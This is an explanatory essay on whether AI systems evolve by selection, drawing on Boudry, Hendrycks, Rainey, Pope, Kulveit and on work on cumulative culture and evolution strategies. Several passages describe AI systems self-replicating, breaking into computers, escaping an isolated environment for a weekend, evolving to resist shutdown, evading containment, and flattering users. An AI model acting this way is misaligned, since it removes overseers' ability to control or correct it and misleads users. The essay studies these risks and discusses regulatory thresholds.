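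Boudry and Friederich discuss two limits of the comparison. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general AI could cause harm in many different ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich accept that both differences could make AI harder to regulate, but deny that either makes selection blind. Customers, companies and regulators would still choose systems for their own reasons.

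Müller and colleagues, as quoted by Boudry, reply that these choices may conflict. A company may select for docility, while platforms that use its model may select for holding users' attention, and criminals for the ability to attack. Anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Boudry thinks this is still breeding, with many breeders. Medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan, and breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dog, so he sees no reason for all AI systems to converge on one selfish type. He blames harmful systems on the intentions of the people who make them, just as he blames tobacco companies for designing addictive cigarettes.

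He makes a good case about the cause, but his answer is less useful for predicting what will happen. When thousands of people copy and alter public models for their own purposes, no single breeder can slow or reverse the process, even if a person decides to make each copy.

### AI systems that reproduce without human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve a drive to survive if they copied themselves without human control, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. The systems might then resist being switched off, which would be a grave danger. Boudry thinks someone will plausibly release such systems at some point, by accident or out of malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

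Müller and colleagues say evaluations have found that some current AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instructions and can break into other computers to do so. They think this ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible, but they do not claim that the ability evolved.

A reader of *What Does AI Want?* argued that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and continued for a weekend without human help. For natural selection to begin, the agents would also have to leave altered copies of themselves, some of which were better than others at leaving further copies.

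If AI systems began to evolve by natural selection, attempts to stop them could make them harder to stop. Müller and colleagues compare containment to antibiotics. A treatment that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and a control that stops most AI systems would leave those best able to evade it. Boudry accepts this, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He expects domesticated AI systems to help find the feral ones, and thinks only extremely fast self-improvement, which he considers implausible, could give one side a permanent victory. Computer viruses are a weak precedent, though, because most have no source of mutations, so people have to write the new ones.

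Feral AI would also start with traits that came from its developers. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral dogs still have many traits that breeders gave their ancestors, and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems that escaped might likewise be docile at first. How long they stayed docile would depend on how quickly they reproduced and how much docility reduced their success.

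Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems that escaped human control would plan their own successors, because deliberate design would improve them faster than blind trial. This would be recursive self-improvement, and on this view natural selection matters less as AI becomes more capable. But planning does not eliminate selection. Companies plan their products carefully, and competition still determines which companies survive.

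### Humans and AI as parts of one evolving unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests that people and AI could become parts of a single unit on which selection acts, rather than remain separate populations. The cells of animals and plants are a biological precedent, since they descend from a partnership between two kinds of microbe that once reproduced separately.

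For natural selection to act on pairs of humans and AI systems, children would have to inherit the effects that AI has on their parents' reproductive success. Children already inherit their parents' genes. If parents also copied the algorithms from their AI devices to their children's, each pair would resemble the one before it. Pairs that worked well together might have more children, and selection would then favour some combinations over others. Rainey argues that cultural practices could impose this arrangement from outside, so it would not have to evolve first.

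*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that growing dependence between people and AI could move them toward becoming one. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, a summary of Rainey's later work, explains that dependence is not enough by itself, because a new component has to become part of the system that passes from parent to offspring. Variation, inheritance and selection can then act on the whole combination.

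Such a unit would evolve slowly, because it could reproduce no faster than people do. Even if one type of pair left 10% more children than the others, it would take about 96 generations, or 2,400 years, to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. Families would also have to keep passing on their own algorithms throughout, even as companies offered newer ones every few months. Rainey's mechanism could eventually change what counts as an individual, but it would not cause a rapid rise in AI ability.

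### Who decides which systems get copied

The dispute about ecosystem evolution turns on facts that developers could record. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators ask whether a system can "become a lineage", and suggest checking five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new agents without a person's approval.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
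3. It has some way to vary them, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
4. Rewards, test scores, market success or the evasion of controls favour some variants.
5. It has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers, robots or a web browser.

Some systems already have several of these. In Continual Harness, an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a single long run. This gives it variation and persistence, but one agent is not yet a population. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for such components, and to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Those records would show whether people were still deciding which systems to copy.

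People could make every copy and still fail to control the result if the traits that get models copied differ from the ones developers want. Suppose developers want accurate answers but users prefer flattering ones. Users will choose the flattering models, and other companies may imitate those models. In the Price equation, the selection term for flattery is positive. If developers train each new version to flatter less, the second term is negative, and the sum shows which influence is stronger.

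Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that models have scored better over time on tests of whether they behave as intended. This is some evidence that developers are controlling which traits persist, although a model can improve on such tests without improving as much in actual use. Tracking unwanted traits across several generations of widely copied models would give better evidence. If those traits kept spreading despite repeated efforts to remove them, that would support Hendrycks. The comparison with domestication would be much more convincing if they declined in public models as well as in those that companies control.

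## What caused the rapid rise of human abilities

Forecasts based on human history need to explain why humans became so much more capable than other apes. There are three main explanations. One is that a change in the brain gave our ancestors general reasoning, which is how many people interpret the comparison with chimpanzees. Pope's is that our ancestors became able to pass on more of what they had learned. Jan Kulveit, who replied to Pope in 2023, suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search, which ran across many brains and continued when individuals died. In his account, this search was faster than genetic evolution and discovered fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists.

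Pope and Kulveit both point to culture, but they disagree about what was new. Pope says it was the amount of learning that survived each generation. Kulveit says practices themselves began to spread and compete, which they could do once each person who had a practice passed it on to more than one other person on average. Small differences in teaching can therefore decide whether a practice dies out or spreads. Suppose 100 people know a technique, and every 100 who know it teach it to 90 others before they die. After 20 rounds, only 12 people know it. If every 100 teach it to 110 others instead, 673 people do.

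The three explanations lead to different expectations about AI:

| Cause of the human rise | What it would predict for AI |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | A new model or design becomes far more capable in many fields at once, even when it works alone |
| A wider channel | No jump on the human scale, unless developers are wasting a similarly large amount of learning |
| A new search process | A jump could occur when many systems start to copy and improve one another's methods, even if no single model gets better |

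### Kulveit's case against an unused channel

Pope assumes that animals lose almost everything they learn when they die. Kulveit replies that animals have many ways to influence their young besides genes, including teaching and imitation, chemical marks that alter how genes work, conditions in the womb, microbes that mothers pass on, and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. These routes evolved repeatedly because they are so useful. Kulveit finds it odd that no species passed on more to its young earlier, if doing so could by itself have brought enormous gains.

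These routes differ greatly in what they pass on. A commenter on Kulveit's reply pointed out that chemical marks only adjust how much protein a gene makes, and that a dam shelters young beavers without teaching them how to build one. Imitation and teaching matter most for Pope's argument, and Kulveit's case for them relies on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in certain frontal and parietal areas of the monkey brain. Kulveit infers that monkeys have a large capacity for learning by imitation, much of it unused.

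Current neuroscience gives this inference only partial support. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed a decade of research and found strong evidence that the human brain areas associated with mirror neurons help people copy body movements, but not that these areas infer other people's intentions. They also concluded that mirror neurons develop largely through ordinary association. For instance, a monkey sees its own hand whenever it grasps something, so its brain can link the sight to the movement. Mirror neurons may therefore not have evolved for imitation. The 10% figure counts the cells that respond and doesn't measure how much a monkey can learn from a demonstration. Macaques, the monkeys in which scientists discovered these cells, rarely copy new actions.

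Pope answered that the other channels had already reached their limit. They give each generation the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide. Suppose, for example, that each generation of a group discovers 10 useful skills, and that half of the group's skills disappear when the next generation takes over. The total levels off at 20, because the group then loses 10 skills for every 10 it gains. If only a tenth of the skills disappear, the total levels off at 100, and if 1% disappear, at 1,000. Other animals can therefore have culture without undermining Pope's argument, as long as our ancestors lost much less of theirs.

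Kulveit does not accept that capacity was the limit. He thinks young animals could learn more from their parents than they do, but that the extra learning is usually not worth it. If so, something else must first have made learning from others more valuable, and evolution widened the channel afterwards. He compares symbolic language to a modem, which used the large capacity that voice calls left idle in existing telephone wires. Language might likewise have let our ancestors make much better use of channels that apes already had, and that change could have happened quickly.

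He also warns against inferring the cause from present-day humans. Human children learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, which seems to support Pope, but this ability may be a result of culture, since human genes have been evolving alongside culture for roughly ten thousand generations. Similarly, Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but this doesn't show that their ancestors had an unused capacity for loyalty.

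To show how abruptly culture could have started, Kulveit imagines a world in which any human ancestor who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. The string contains no more information than 16 typed characters, so even a poor channel could carry it. Better copying brings no benefit until someone finds the string, at which point the whole gain is available immediately. Even if the string passed only from parent to child, the share of people who knew it would rise from 1% to 99% in about 23 generations, or less than 600 years.

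Real inventions were probably less abrupt than this. People could keep a natural fire burning before they knew how to light one, and a few shared signs are useful without grammar. Kulveit argues that we do not know whether culture began with something like the string or with a gradual improvement in copying. This uncertainty matters because *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* dismisses the human precedent only on the condition that we understand its cause.

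In a later exchange, Pope said that wasted learning was necessary for the human acceleration but may not have been sufficient. A species might also need, for example, a favourable environment or a life on land. Kulveit thought this version more likely to be true but much less informative about AI. He asked whether the energy stored in wood, which our ancestors released with fire, would also count as an unused resource. If it does, the absence of one kind of waste in AI training does not rule out a jump in abilities from some other source.

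### Brains and tools over three million years

The archaeological record shows roughly when brains and tools changed. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the period before farming. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. The table compares later dates from Key's review with the phases of brain growth in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022), which draws on fourteen earlier studies.

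| Years ago | Brain size | Tools and practices |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change | Simple sharp flakes of the Oldowan type, from 2.9 million |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth | Hand-axes of the Acheulean type, from about 1.75 million; regular manufacture of bone tools by 1.5 million |
| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change | Possible use of fire, which is certain by 780,000; barbed bone points by 800,000 |
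| 700,000 to 10,000 | Growth | Wooden spears and digging sticks by 400,000; flakes from carefully prepared stones, widespread by about 300,000 |

Researchers disagree about these phases. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and repeated their calculations 1,000 times, varying the uncertain dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead finds long periods without growth. It agrees that brains grew about fourfold overall, from 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to an average of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens* late in the Stone Age.

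If growth accelerated as Püschel and colleagues believe, brains and culture may have driven each other. Key describes several ways this could have worked. For example, stone tools, and later cooking, made food easier to chew and digest, so our ancestors could manage with smaller teeth and guts. A smaller gut left more energy for the brain, and a larger brain made it possible to find better food. There may be no simple answer to which came first. The best-established case of culture changing genes is much more recent. After people began to keep herds for milk, several populations independently evolved the ability to digest it as adults. Key acknowledges that many of his older examples are conjecture, partly because almost no DNA survives from the African Stone Age.

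Brain size alone poorly explains the rapid rise of human abilities. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's. Yet it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Human brains have also shrunk somewhat since the late Stone Age, while human abilities have grown faster than ever. The brain's wiring may matter more than its size, but skulls preserve little evidence of wiring.

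Stone tools became difficult to make only long after they first appeared. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages and compared them with the number that apes or untrained people use. Until about 1.8 million years ago, ancient methods stayed within that range, and for the next 1.2 million years they barely exceeded it. After about 600,000 years ago, some methods took as many as 18 steps, which suggests that toolmakers were building on methods that no individual would have invented alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the first cumulative culture in this broad period. It mentions stone-tipped spears, which require an adhesive and several parts and would be hard to learn to make just by watching.

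Our ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before clear signs of cumulative culture appear, and they do not seem to have repeatedly lost the skill. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make tools. This fits Kulveit's view that a working channel between generations is not enough. However, people could have reinvented simple flakes, so an unbroken record does not prove that each generation learned from the last.

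In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) looked more directly at how people passed on knowledge, assessing what kind of teaching each of 103 practices that arose in the Stone Age would need to survive. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. In their account, new practices and better ways of teaching developed together. But because they infer the teaching from the practices, their method cannot easily show which came first.

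Farming is another problem for any explanation based on one event. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and then independently in at least six places. A reader who agreed with Kulveit suggested that evolution spent most of that time improving the wiring of an already large brain. But people had begun to settle the world beyond Africa by about 55,000 years ago. If all the later farmers needed the same genetic change, it had probably occurred by then, which leaves a delay of more than 40,000 years. Either accumulated knowledge of plants or the warmer, more stable climate after the last ice age could explain the delay.

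### Children and other primates

Experiments on living animals can test reasoning and social learning separately. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, children and chimpanzees succeeded in about 68% of trials. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution, children succeeded in about 74% and the apes in about a third. This suggests that young children surpass chimpanzees at learning from others before they surpass them at physical reasoning. The comparison may favour children, though, because every demonstrator was human.

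In *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children could build up a solution in stages. Their puzzle box had three stages, each of which built on the one before, and longer sequences of actions earned better rewards. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin had after 53. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups, at least two children reached the third stage.

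*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the children often taught each other, copied each other and shared their rewards, whereas the chimpanzees and monkeys did not. Dean and colleagues concluded that a package of such abilities made cumulative culture possible. But these children had grown up among people who teach, and their ancestors had lived with culture for hundreds of thousands of years. The experiment identifies abilities that help a group accumulate knowledge today, but it cannot show that these abilities came before cumulative culture.

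Apes may also fail to improve a technique because they see no need to. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get food from a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Few switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of those who had seen an alternative switched, and most of these later combined parts of what they had learned to get food from the original box. This supports Kulveit's suggestion that animals do not always use the capacity they have.

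Children switch methods more readily. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five. Most gave up an inefficient method after seeing a better one, although 85% of those who switched went back to the old method at least once.

### Cumulative culture in chimpanzees and bumblebees

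Until recently, many researchers thought that only people could learn skills from others that they could not invent alone. In their "zone of latent solutions" account, apes may learn from each other where to look or what to use, but each ape works out the technique for itself. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged the claim that only people can learn such skills from others.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer back. None succeeded in three months, though thieves later stole many of the recordings from that period. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Fourteen of the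 other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching it at least nine times. It was still hard to copy. A chimpanzee named Renate saw 406 successful attempts and never managed one.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with a box that a bee could open only by pushing aside a blue tab and then a red one. Bees in three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. Five of the 15 bees that foraged alongside trained demonstrators learned to open the box. The demonstrators needed about two days of training, during which the researchers put sugar under the blue tab because bees would not perform an unrewarded step.

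Both results weaken the idea that our ancestors were the first animals able to copy difficult skills. But in each case a person designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. The experiments also tested only whether animals could learn a finished skill, not whether they would improve it over generations. Other species may therefore be limited less by their ability to copy than by how rarely they invent something worth copying.

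Evidence of improvement in other species is weaker. Some techniques of wild chimpanzees, such as extracting honey from underground nests, seem to build on simpler ones, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers have inferred this history, not observed it. Homing pigeons find shorter routes when researchers repeatedly replace one member of a pair with a new bird. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this effect in a computer model whose agents had no sophisticated thought or communication. But a route can be shortened only so far, whereas people can also make use of entirely new phenomena, as when they moved from muscle power to steam.

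The open-endedness of human culture may matter more than its accumulation. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal culture and other non-genetic inheritance, and concluded that other species also have accurate copying and cumulative change, but only human culture has an open-ended range. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which become more complex over time and spread between groups. Morgan says that animal cultures eventually stop developing, and he attributes the difference to people's ability to plan long sequences of actions.

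Morgan and Feldman's view supports parts of all three explanations. Kulveit is right that the channels already existed, and Pope is right that they stopped adding much. But if they stopped because animals could imagine only a limited range of actions, then part of the change that mattered was in how our ancestors thought. The question remains open. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, agree that only people have the potential for open-ended cultural evolution, and are among those using computer models to study how it could arise.

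Human abilities could also have crossed a threshold without a sudden change in any one brain. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports a tournament between strategies for learning from others. Strategies that put effort into refining existing behaviour generally did badly when little of it was already refined. Cumulative culture may therefore be rare because its first steps are seldom worthwhile, even though later steps bring large benefits.

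### Population size and the loss of tools in Tasmania

If culture is a search by many brains, the number of people taking part should matter. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and a larger group produces more of these. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

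change in average skill = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, b is how much copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a is 8 times b for a simple skill and 10 times b for a harder one, the simple skill improves in groups of more than about 1,700 learners, but the harder one improves only in groups of more than about 12,400. A group of 4,000 would therefore keep improving the simple skill while slowly losing the harder one.

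Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and they lacked bone tools, fitted clothing and much of the fishing equipment used on the mainland. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites this as a well-known example of how a small or isolated population can lose useful technology.

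Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found support for the model. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool for fishing and gathering seafood, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But Collard and colleagues (2005) compared 20 hunter-gatherer societies and found that tools were more elaborate where food was less reliable, while population size made no clear difference. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that models like Henrich's rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological evidence does not support them. Other critics think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed.

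Laboratory experiments give the idea some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such studies, reports that people improve objects and solutions more reliably in larger or partly connected groups, and when they can teach or talk to each other. In one experiment, successive participants made a wheel roll faster by copying what had worked, without understanding why it did. This counts against the claim that every cultural advance needs better reasoning, though the role of reasoning is unsettled, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. These experiments last hours, and everyone in them already has a modern human brain, so they cannot show how the process began.

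### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Better dates for genetic changes would help test the claim that general reasoning came first. The claim would gain support if genetic changes affecting brain wiring spread shortly before tools became complex. If most of them spread afterward, they would look more like adaptations to culture. Researchers may never recover old enough DNA in Africa, but living people's genomes also contain some information about when variants spread.

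Animal experiments could test the other two explanations. Researchers might teach a group of chimpanzees a technique that leaves room for improvement, then replace the group's members one at a time over many years. If Pope is right, the technique will improve as long as the animals can pass on enough of what they learn. If they copy it accurately for generations without improving it, a limit on how much they can pass on cannot be the main obstacle. Kulveit imagines instead teaching sign language to a group of wild apes. If the language lasted and the group began to gain many other skills, that would suggest symbols matter more than the number of things each ape can remember.

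Comparable tests are easier to run on AI because developers can copy a system exactly and change one thing at a time. They could let one group of identical models share methods and keep the best ones for months, while each model in a second group kept only its own notes and a third group did neither. If the first group did much better than the others, that would favour Kulveit's explanation as a guide to AI. If keeping their own notes gave the models most of the gain, Pope's mechanism would matter more. If neither helped much until developers switched to a slightly better model, and that model then improved quickly even when working alone, the result would resemble the jump in general reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

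## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Forecasters who compare a training run to the evolution of the human brain assume that gradient descent and natural selection work in similar ways. Theorists have found close mathematical links between them. But two processes can follow the same equation at very different speeds, so a forecast also depends on how much progress each process makes per step and how many resources each step uses.

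### Selection and Bayes's theorem

In a population of several types, each type's share grows or shrinks according to its fitness. A person who uses Bayes's theorem to weigh several hypotheses changes their probabilities in the same way when new evidence arrives:

new share of a type = old share × (its fitness / average fitness)

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × (its likelihood / average likelihood)

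The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin is biased to land heads 55% of the time, and a 99% chance that it is fair. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it is biased rise by a factor of 1.1, just as the ratio of type A to type B did in each generation of the earlier example. After 50 heads in a row, the gambler thinks the coin is probably biased.

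Neither rule can create anything new. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero, and so does the share of a type that does not exist.

Biologists disagree about how useful the link between selection and Bayes's theorem is. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) criticises the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank for dismissing the link as adding little. The paper accepts that the usual mathematics of selection already has a Bayesian form, but argues that the link lets biologists apply results from statistics, machine learning and control theory.

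### Frank's general equation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, includes Bayes's theorem in a broader comparison. He starts from the Price equation, the formula for the change in a trait's average that Hendrycks applied to AI systems, and rearranges it into a rule that covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods:

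change = M × f + b + noise

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter, and M determines how much a given slope changes that trait or parameter. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which many training programs use to carry part of earlier steps into the next.

In natural selection, M measures how much the traits vary in the population. Suppose the lengths of fish in a lake have a variance of 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises a fish's relative fitness by 0.05. If offspring match their parents, the average length rises by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 centimetres in a generation. If all the fish were the same length, the average would not rise, however useful extra length might be. In simple gradient descent, M is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses, so every parameter with a nonzero slope moves.

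Strong selection also uses up variation as the better variants replace the others, and mutation can take a long time to supply more. Frank notes that CMA-ES, a popular search method modelled on evolution, avoids this by deliberately maintaining enough variation. He treats populations and single networks as two ends of a range. As the members of a population become more alike, the statistical slope across them approaches the ordinary gradient at one point.

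Frank describes his rule as a universal mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and says it begins as a way of dividing change into parts. The rule fits fast and slow learners equally well, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent and evolution to work at similar speeds.

### How random mutations can follow a gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that mutates a network by adding a small random number to each parameter, then measures the error. The procedure keeps the change if the error has not risen, and otherwise restores the old parameters and tries again. They proved that as the mutations become smaller, the network's path during training approaches that of a form of gradient descent with random noise added.

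Close to the network's current parameters, the error resembles the height of an evenly sloping hillside. About half of all random steps lead uphill, and the procedure rejects them. The remaining steps lead downhill at many different angles, but their sideways parts cancel on average. The average accepted step therefore points straight down the slope, the same direction gradient descent takes.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this on two networks, one with 90 parameters and the other with 7,489, both learning to reproduce a wave. The average of 1,000 runs of the small network, and of 100 runs of the large one, closely matched the results of gradient descent. The procedure doesn't require a population, since it can work by keeping or rejecting mutations to a single network.

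Individual runs match much less well. According to the paper's formulas, each attempted mutation moves the larger network downhill by an average of only about 0.4 times the mutation size, but typically moves it about 61 times the mutation size in other directions. The match also breaks down for large mutations and does not extend to mutations that change the network's structure or to populations whose members interact. Organisms have mutations with large effects, and many organisms mix their genes through sex, so the proof covers only a very simple form of selection.

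### Fitness and training objectives

Developers give a training run an explicit objective, such as predicting the next word. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, liken a network's error to a simple fitness landscape that stays fixed while the parameters move down its slopes. In nature, the landscape changes with the climate, other species and the population itself.

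Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argues that fitness is not a target of evolution in the way an error score is a target of training. His example is England's peppered moths, which were mostly light until factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths became common, and light ones returned after the pollution fell. In each period, fitness measured how strongly conditions favoured one colour.

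Sotala makes the same point with an imagined breeder who wants light moths. Each copy of the gene for light colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark colour leaves 32.5. The breeder's target is light colour, and these figures, which are the genes' fitnesses, only measure how strongly he is selecting for it.

Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit, so each leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

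One critic replied that in both periods the moths that spread were those that survived and reproduced better, so it is reasonable to call survival and reproduction the target. The critic added that the demands of training can also shift. For example, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself may at first gain from a crude tactic that stops working once its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that the program's goal is always to win, whereas selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour those that do not.

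Whether conditions reverse affects speed more than whether fitness counts as a target, because a reversal undoes earlier progress. If selection makes moths one shade darker in each of ten generations and one shade lighter in each of the next nine, they end up only one shade darker after nineteen generations. Developers can avoid this by keeping the objective fixed for a whole training run. If they change it, the network may lose old abilities because, as Erden and Faltings explain, training on a new task puts no pressure on it to keep them. Similarly, a species that moves to a cold climate may lose its adaptations to heat.

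### Finding a direction by trial

Gradient descent calculates the direction of each change, whereas selection depends on blind trial. An engineer could also estimate the gradient by trial. She would run the network once, change one parameter slightly, run it again to see how the error changed, and repeat this for every other parameter. A single training step would take four runs for a network with three parameters. For a network with 7 billion, it would take 7 billion and one runs, or 81 days at a thousand runs per second.

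Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, avoids this by working backwards from the error through the network's layers and reusing the slopes it has already calculated. This takes roughly as much computation as two more runs, however many parameters there are, so a full step takes about as much as three runs.

This comparison suggests that random variation should be hopeless for large networks. Earlier researchers who used it typically needed populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, improved language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using a population of only 30. Their method belongs to a family called evolution strategies, and each round has four steps:

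1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different pattern of small random changes to the parameters of each.
2. Score every copy on the same set of problems.
3. Average the 30 patterns, giving positive weight to those of copies that scored above average and negative weight to the rest.
4. Move the original model a short way in the resulting direction, and discard the copies.

They tested the method on a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 31% to 67% correct. The best result from reinforcement learning, the usual method for such tasks, was 55%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely.

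A separate group, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), found a smaller gap between the two methods in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, which compared them on number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading. After 300 steps, evolution strategies led on every task, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Why the simple count misleads

The figure of three runs per step applies when a program can calculate how the error depends on the parameters, as it can when a model predicts the next word of a known text. The program can't calculate this when the answer to a puzzle is scored only as right or wrong, so reinforcement learning also depends on trial and error, though it varies the model's answers instead of its parameters.

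The engineer also doesn't need the whole gradient, which would take 7 billion runs to measure, because a model can improve with any step that does more good than harm. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as several of Qiu's team, examines how 30 copies can be enough to find such a step. It reports that partway through training, all 30 copies often score worse than the original model, yet the model keeps improving.

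Random changes to billions of parameters do some general damage. But the patterns of change are all almost the same overall size, so every copy of the model suffers roughly the same damage, and comparing each copy's score with the average removes it. The remaining differences show which patterns point in slightly better directions. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's pattern, scaled down to a short step, the model improved less than when they averaged all 30 patterns.

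The final step also does much less damage than the random changes to the copies. In the experiments it is about one eleventh as long, and damage grows with the square of the length, so it does about 120 times less damage. If the random changes lower each copy's score by 10 points, random movement in the final step lowers the model's score by only about 0.08 points with 30 copies, and the model improves if the useful part of the step gains more than this. The loss would be about 0.8 points with 3 copies and 0.008 with 300. Going from 3 copies to 30 therefore helps far more than going from 30 to 300, which fits the finding that the gain per step levels off at around 30.

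A model with 7 billion parameters still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in a useful one. It can tolerate this because most directions have little effect on its performance.

Hoy and colleagues measured this drift in a model with 4 billion parameters. Their formula for a random walk predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps, and the model moved 87.3. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on the same puzzle after moving the model only 1.0.

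The drift can have side effects. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model tuned by evolution strategies fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the one tuned by reinforcement learning rose to 78.3%. But the model tuned by evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions.

Evolution strategies also used far more attempts than reinforcement learning in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. The reported settings of 300 steps, 30 copies and 200 questions work out to 1.8 million answers per task, compared with about 32,000 for reinforcement learning. But Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies needed fewer samples in their own experiments.

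Researchers disagree about how far the method can scale. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the parameters directly becomes ineffective and unstable in large language models, and restricts the search to a few promising directions. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes some failures of very small populations to score standardisation. With two copies, the standardised scores are always plus one and minus one, so a tiny difference in the original scores counts as much as a huge one. Runs that collapsed with standardisation no longer did so when it was turned off.

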